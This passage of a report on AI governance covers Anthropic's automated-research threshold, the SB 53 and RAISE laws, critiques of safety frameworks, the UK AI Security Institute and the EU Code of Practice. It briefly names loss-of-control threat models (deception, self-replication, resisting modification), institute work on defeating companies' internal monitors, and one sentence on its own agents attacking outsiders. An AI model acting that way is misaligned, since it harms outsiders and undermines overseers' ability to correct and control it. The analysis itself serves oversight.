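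Gains from progress multiply, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In the example in Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two normal years, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would probably not double the rate of progress, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

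### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic had been finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. In its August risk report, it estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two, and in September it still found no sustained doubling.

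METR then spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. It also found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

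In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with the 81-fold gain that counts as a doubling. Measures of AI progress are far too rough to distinguish the two. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Comparing progress with a year earlier does not settle the question either, because the policy's baseline is a world in which AI contributes little to research, and AI may already have been contributing by 2025.

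On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

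Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the company has already done the research that doubled it. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the company's judgement, because it kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they leave the public relying on METR. The group takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

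Reaching a threshold without adequate protections would have meant a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it activates a list of plans. These include ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' tendencies, and keeping records of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November the company announced it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it a step towards a higher standard. The policy did not require the delay, but the threshold may have contributed, since the announcement came 20 days after the filing.

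No government appears to require developers to test whether AI is doubling their pace of research. In September, OpenAI argued that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and called for international standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In his November post, Amodei asked for a law with mandatory independent testing, limits on AI systems improving AI, and a regulator able to block even internal training. These requests suggest that the companies do not already face such requirements.

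### How the frameworks became law

State legislators took up the frameworks after a stricter approach failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project formally backed the bill as its sponsors.

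SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The last two behaviours resemble safety researchers' scenarios of autonomous and deceptive models.

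The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, as quoted by METR, requires each developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses those capabilities and what it does about them. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

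The law requires a company to disclose what it will do and then do it. It doesn't prescribe any test or set a capability threshold, so a company can comply by describing an easy test and carrying it out. Automated AI research is not one of the three behaviours, but a company would have to consider it if it could lead to one of them.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company subject to these duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A broken promise to run a particular test by a particular date is easier to detect than a broken promise to consider testing where appropriate, so the law may discourage the detailed promises that made the frameworks useful.

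The largest developers have responded by writing separate documents for the law. Anthropic keeps its main policy focused on the dangers it considers worst, such as threats to human existence, and handles SB 53's definition elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. One reason for separate documents is that a company's own policy may address much larger harms than the law does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, so an incident could be a catastrophe under Californian law and still be more than a hundred times too small for that framework.

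The risks covered also differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, which the company tracks under its own policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) cites Nathan Calvin of Encode, who objects that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on internal use. If he is right, the lack of binding rules on internal use is a serious gap, because companies automate their research internally.

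The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53, including its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires developers to disclose and follow a safety framework but does not prescribe tests. Illinois also requires a framework by law, under SB 315.

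GovAI calls company frameworks a foundation for the Californian and New York laws. The laws' wording supports this, since legislators starting from scratch would probably not have asked each company for a document with tiered capability thresholds. METR's idea therefore became law mainly through the companies that had adopted it. Company interest helps explain why it succeeded where SB 1047 had failed, because the new laws mostly require large developers to publish and follow frameworks that many of them had already written. These duties may not last, since Anthropic, which supported SB 53, later sent Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

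### Do the frameworks commit companies to anything?

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

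The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than the low scores themselves, because an AI company can't easily call a practice impossible when another has already promised it. Whether a young industry should meet nuclear standards is debatable. The gap was widest in governance, where the best combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

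These scores rate only the written frameworks, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions it never wrote down. SaferAI based the criteria largely on its own earlier work, so a group with other priorities might rank the companies differently. Anthropic's score of 34% predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) graded each provision of the framework by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, and compared the framework's coverage with 24 categories of AI risk in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database. They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories but doesn't demand evaluation in any. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of the company's internal safety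 group or decide without it, subject to oversight by a board committee that he co-led.

Coggins and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's framework demands nothing depends partly on their method. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they point out that the framework is only a PDF file. No voluntary policy could meet that standard. They also say that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. But OpenAI had dropped that label because it made no practical difference, which suggests the framework is closer to permitting release than encouraging it. Their finding about the chief executive is stronger because it rests on what the text allows that person to do.

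Other critics reached a similar view just by reading the framework. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for connecting tests and safeguards more clearly, but complained that it rarely states how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Without a stated standard, the company can always judge its safeguards sufficient.

The companies reply that nobody knows enough to write rigid rules. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be needed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said its changes focused more sharply on the most important risks and gave clearer guidance on managing them. Experience partly supports the companies' argument. RE-Bench would have been a reasonable test to write into a policy in 2024, but a company still bound to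 it two years later would be using a test that agents had outgrown.

This is a good argument for letting companies change their tests, but a much weaker one for leaving open what happens once a model crosses a threshold. A company that does not know how best to measure automated research can still say who decides that the threshold has been met, how soon they must publish the decision and what work stops until safeguards are ready. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording on these points, such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause. They also warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any one company seeming to lower its own.

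### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers set thresholds together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in an essay on 22 November. Eight days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

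OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always assigns equal probability to two possible continuations has a perplexity of two, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki put the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

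Perplexity is hard to improve by learning the tricks of a particular test, provided the text is new to the model. But OpenAI measured it on private code that rivals cannot use, and different text would give different numbers. Pachocki himself notes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task, that nobody knows how low it can go, and that a model that reasons step by step before answering becomes more capable without its perplexity falling. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became considerably more dangerous.

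The proposal also departs from METR's original idea. A threshold for biological weapons comes from a threat model, so it shows which harm to expect and which safeguard to prepare. Because a perplexity of 2.0 shows neither, OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations. But a general measure might catch dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and nearly all the existing frameworks scored close to zero in that area.

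Shared thresholds would answer the objection that led Anthropic to drop its promise, since a company that stopped at a common limit would not be stopping alone. OpenAI also complained about acting alone, saying it had paused work on its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to Pachocki's plan when he published it, and OpenAI has not said who would check the measurements or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

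## The UK AI Security Institute: how its staff and remit set its tests

In November 2023 British ministers launched a state testing body, the AI Safety Institute, so that AI developers would not be "marking their own homework", as the UK government put it in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute decides which dangers to look for and shares its findings with companies and other governments, but it is not a regulator and has no say over releases.

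### Who built it

The institute began as a taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told to build a research team to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, his department had one employee with experience in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. In a progress report that September, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth measured success by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total had risen from 3 years to 50, and it reached 150 by the end of October.

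A specialist in discrimination law or consumer protection would have added nothing to that total. The early team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety research groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hogarth admitted in the taskforce's second progress report, also titled *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that the government could not match company salaries and had to attract recruits through its mission. That mission appeals most to people who already think the risks are grave, so the team would probably have leaned toward that view even if nobody had selected recruits for it.

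The exceptions included Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and joined to work on social harms, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. The UK government reported in February 2024 that Summerfield would lead research on societal impacts. He later co-wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, the critique of research on scheming.

The first advisory board had seven members. Two were AI researchers, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Yoshua Bengio. Three held senior national security posts, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The other two were a doctor and the prime minister's representative for the coming AI Safety Summit.

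By the end of October the taskforce also had 11 partner organisations. Four were safety research groups: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. RAND and Gryphon Scientific had experience with biological risks, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks. The others were the Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined, Advai and Faculty.

The partners' tasks matched their specialities. ARC Evals was to help assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit, and Apollo worked on loss of control. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help govern technology, lent its two founders to the taskforce to develop tests of social effects. Hogarth called all these arrangements partnerships and did not say which involved payment. The institute later paid for some outside work directly. For example, it funded the research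 group Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how they expected their own work to be automated and how to test for the abilities that automation would require.

These ties help explain why the British guidance of October 2023 used ARC's term "autonomous replication and adaptation". By early September, Christiano was advising the taskforce, ARC Evals was a partner, and Hogarth had used the same term to describe its work. The officials who wrote the guidance could therefore learn about ARC's threat model directly.

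### Bletchley and the first list of tests

The organisers of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park chose misuse and loss of control as its two main subjects. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, they did not mean to play down wider risks to society, which other international bodies were already working on. The taskforce's demonstrations at the summit were broader and included societal harm.

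The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), appeared at the time of the summit and set four priorities for testing:

- abilities that could help malicious people, for example in cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy
- weaknesses in the safeguards that are meant to prevent misuse
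- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate autonomously or adapt to attempts to intervene

For the priority on societal effects, the government planned to build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other British bodies that study how AI affects people now. The abilities listed under loss of control came from safety researchers' threat models.

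The government argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work required very sensitive knowledge. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also defended attention to more disputed dangers by quoting the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought it was sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously".

### What left and what entered

The institute's stated focus changed at least twice over the next three years.

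| Date | Main focus | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Misuse, societal impacts, safeguards and loss of control | The taskforce's other work stayed with the department | To minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI |
| February 2025 | Serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Bias left the list and crime gained a larger place | A clearer and more focused remit |
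| October 2026 | Technical practices that developers most urgently need | More attention went to how companies build their models | Risks now emerge during development, before release |

The taskforce began with a wider remit than the institute that replaced it. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that only the safety research and testing moved to the institute, while the department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities. The Center for AI Safety, one of the partners, nevertheless wrote in *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the British body had changed names several times but its purpose had "always been the same".

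The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks from the technology, not on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 list had included bias but not freedom of speech. Mentioning the two together suggests that ministers wanted to avoid accusations of censorship. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, the head of an AI security company worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue.

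Britain was also moving closer to the United States. That same month both governments declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance put growth ahead of safety regulation. Diplomacy is therefore a plausible motive for the new name, though the timing doesn't prove it.

The change in practice was smaller than the announcement implied. The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, along with safeguards, but not societal impacts. None of the posts the institute lists from the year before its renaming has "bias" in its title. A post with a more general title could include a test of bias, but bias does not seem to have been a large part of the institute's published work even when it was an official priority.

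Other research on society continued under the new name. The institute studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people and why they flatter users. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the societal impacts section of the institute's December 2025 trends report covered political information, emotional support and the use of AI agents in finance. Some of these subjects, such as persuasion, fit a security remit more easily than discrimination by an ordinary hiring tool does, because a hostile state could use a persuasive chatbot.

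The institute kept working on loss of control after it was renamed. Within a month it set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and in April it published RepliBench. By February 2026 it had assembled £27 million from several funders for outside research on alignment. Its new work on crime included a method for measuring how much models help with fraud, which reflects the interests of police and ministers more than the threat models of safety researchers.

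In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the institute turned to the practices that developers need and promised to develop them with industry. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the same day that the institute would help develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents.

The institute was already moving in this direction before the summer's incidents gave it an obvious reason to. On 23 July, five days before it detected its own agents attacking outsiders, it published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. It had also been working with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards since at least 2025.

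### How its view of the risks reaches other governments

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to a shared review of the science on advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it and based his secretariat at the institute. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from November 2025, still reflects this arrangement. It is Crown property and lists the British technology department as the contact for enquiries.

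The report summarises existing research and recommends no policies, but the choice of research also influences what officials notice. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, more than 100 experts work on it and more than 30 countries and international organisations back it. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) shows how the report reaches officials in another country. Australia had a scientist on the report's advisory panel, four Australian organisations contributed, and the government published the update on its website for policymakers.

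The British government expected the institute's research to inform the report, and the report's interim edition helped the institute choose which risks to test. Bengio also sat on the institute's advisory board. Because of these ties, any agreement between the report and the institute about a risk is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. The panel of national representatives does, however, give other countries a chance to object.

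Joint tests spread methods more directly. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access, and that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute has also given away its testing software, Inspect, and dozens of ready-made evaluations. A new institute with few staff can run these sooner than it could write its own, and it will then test for many of the same things.

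In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. It performed worse than leading American models whose weights are private. In another study that month, the British institute found that two other recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

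Comparing Chinese and American models serves a government's interest in national rivalry as well as safety. Other governments can also bring their own concerns into joint tests, so the subjects do not all come from safety researchers. In July 2025, institutes from several countries tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information as well as cyber threats.

### Access depends on companies and Washington

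The institute could test Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model. Leading AI companies promised the taskforce early access in June 2023, and access has remained voluntary. In a May 2026 Commons exchange, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP called this insufficient and asked for enforceable standards. The minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots.

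The institute's access to models before release became less certain that September. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

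On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

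If the White House only wanted to test first, the request meant a delay, not a permanent ban. But even a delay can defeat the purpose of pre-deployment testing, because if a company releases a model soon after the American review, British testers may not have time to find weaknesses the company could fix before the public uses it.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports this without confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

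Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence of whether the dispute was over, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not name all the models under test. He was confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation but, according to The Indian Express, told reporters that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access had probably recovered by mid-October, but it still depended on decisions in another country.

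The dispute was about which models the institute could test, not which risks it tested for, but a tester that needs a company's consent may hesitate to embarrass that company. The institute has sometimes resisted that pressure. For example, it published unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra in late September.

### Researchers' agenda or ministers' choice?

The early staff list supports the view that one community of researchers set the institute's agenda. Safety groups supplied advisers, employees and more than a third of the partners, and their distinctive threat scenarios were among the founding priorities. The changes after the institute was renamed in February 2025 strengthen this case. Testing for self-replication and deception grew, although ministers who wanted only a conventional security agency would have had little reason to keep it. Bias, which mattered more to other researchers,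 disappeared from the official priorities.

Ministers may instead have wanted a security body from the start and hired the few people who could build one. Sunak gave the taskforce its mission before it had a research team. National security officials, who were already familiar with concerns about weapons and hacking, outnumbered AI researchers on its first advisory board. In 2023, a government that wanted to test frontier models also had very few places to recruit. ARC Evals was one of the few groups that had already tested such models for dangerous abilities, so hiring its staff or working with it does not necessarily mean that ministers shared its priorities.

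The tests suggest that both accounts are partly right. Ministers' security concerns are enough to explain the work on weapons, hacking and crime, and the decision to drop bias shows that ministers could overrule the founding list. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for making the institute an independent body at arm's length from government, which would weaken ministers' control. Researchers' influence is much clearer in the tests for loss of control.

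It is harder to establish why ministers first took loss of control seriously. Hogarth credited Rajkumar, the department's lone AI researcher, with having "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on frontier AI safety. Researchers may therefore have shaped what ministers wanted before the taskforce hired anyone. Records of the advice ministers received in spring 2023 would be better evidence on this than any later list of staff or partners.

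## The EU Code of Practice: choosing the risks that signatories must assess

British testers need a developer's consent, but the European Union has made testing a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to look for and reduce "systemic risks", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The Act leaves open which risks these are, and a code of practice finished in July 2025 specifies them for the companies that sign it.

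### What the law left open

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact may come from a model's wide reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

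Both an engineered pandemic and a rigged election could fit this definition. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives examples that cover much the same subjects as the White House commitments of July 2023, including weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and discrimination. The Act therefore mentioned self-replication before anyone began drafting the code. But a recital imposes no duty by itself, and Article 56 left "the type and nature" of the risks to be identified in the code.

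Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the law.

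### The four specified risks

That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess. The full text, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop or acquire such weapons, or by making the weapons more damaging.
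- Loss of control: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for software flaws.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

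The Code's definition of loss of control draws on much of the safety research described earlier. It lists self-replication, deception, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking and autonomous AI development among the possible causes.

The chapter also lists capabilities that could be sources of risk, and these match at least eight of the nine dangerous capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper. Only political strategy has no clear counterpart. The code uses the phrase "weapon acquisition", where the paper had "weapons acquisition", and both separate capabilities from propensities. This is good evidence that the paper's ideas reached the drafters, but it does not show that they took them directly from the paper, since British guidance and company frameworks had already spread the same ideas widely.

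### How six risks became four

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The first came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The table below shows the first draft's six types of systemic risk, as listed by the law firm Latham & Watkins, and how later versions treated them.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
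|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required, under the original name | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
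| Manipulation | Required, with persuasion | Required if large-scale and harmful | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Required if large-scale | Required if large-scale and illegal | An example of other risks to consider | An example to draw on when looking for other risks |

The discrimination category changed most. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already narrowed it to illegal discrimination, such as when a model leads automated decision systems to treat large numbers of people unlawfully. It also excluded lawful free expression from the category.

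The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains why the drafters removed some risks from the required list. They wanted the list to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They called the removed risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better.

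The argument about capabilities has some force. A simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, but it can't help anyone design a virus. The argument about other laws is weaker because it would also justify removing manipulation from the list. The AI Act already prohibits certain manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the third draft referred to that prohibition in its explanation of harmful manipulation.

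Another possible explanation is that the drafters chose risks that researchers already knew how to test. The second draft's criteria included recognition in major international documents and existing work showing that developers could assess the risk. One of the four documents it named was the international scientific report that Bengio chaired. Such criteria favour any group that has already published a threat model and a test for it, so they may have helped safety researchers' scenarios get onto the list. But they do not explain why the drafters removed discrimination, which stayed on the required list while the criteria were in use and came off in the same draft that dropped them.

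Signatories must still consider discrimination, because the final text requires them to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies and to draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images made without consent. The final version also added public mental health and concentration of power to the examples. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the process as compiling a list of risks and then writing scenarios for those that the signatory identifies. However, the company decides whether any of these other risks is systemic for its model, a choice it doesn't have for the four specified risks.

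### Who drafted it and what people asked for

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, chose independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on identifying and assessing systemic risks, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

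Bengio and Rajkumar had both been involved in Britain's early work on frontier AI, and Bengio had co-written the 2023 paper, so they could have brought ideas from Britain to the EU Code. This does not establish that either of them chose the four risks. Samwald's group was responsible for that subject, although the three groups presented their part of the second draft jointly.

The drafters also received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The survey on the first draft, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked which risks to add to the list and how it should treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Participants had two weeks to reply and could write up to 2,000 characters on each point about transparency or copyright, but only 500 on each point about systemic risks.

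The Commission promised to keep the responses confidential, so it is hard to know who asked for which change. The drafters did say they restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer. Hugging Face published comments on the first draft's systemic risks in *EU AI Act* (2024) and welcomed the draft as an important step. BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* reports that the AI Office invited experts to discuss discrimination, privacy and disinformation alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control.

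When the code came out, the chairs asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the rules on systemic risk to apply only to frontier models. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

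Companies' interests may have influenced the final list. Most published safety frameworks already covered weapons and cyberattacks, so assessing them required little new work from the largest developers, while assessing discrimination would have required more. But manipulation does not fit this explanation, because at least one leading company was dropping it from its framework just as the drafters decided to keep it.

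### Manipulation as a disputed risk

The idea that AI might be more persuasive than humans predates the code. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gave several reasons to expect it. A model can write many replies and send only the most persuasive one, it doesn't get tired, and it has no reputation to protect. Shevlane and colleagues included persuasion and manipulation in their list of dangerous capabilities the same year.

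In April 2025, a month after the third draft of the code appeared, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. But Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

The dispute is partly about which harms are bad enough to justify a test, so the two companies could agree about what models can do and still make different choices. OpenAI's framework covers only mass casualties or enormous financial damage, and a persuasive chatbot has no obvious way to cause either. Its effects would also be hard to measure, because voters change their minds for many reasons. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a manipulated election can qualify even if nobody dies.

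The drafters also found manipulation hard to define. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. A developer could hardly test a model for its effect on trust in the media. The third draft came closer to describing an experiment, in which repeated conversation with a model leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. It also suggested that the risk exists unless the developer can rule it out "without reasonable doubt", which would almost never be possible for a persuasive model. The final definition dropped that standard and focused on deliberate influence over large populations or important decision-makers.

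A study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford researchers has since provided much better evidence about the capability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

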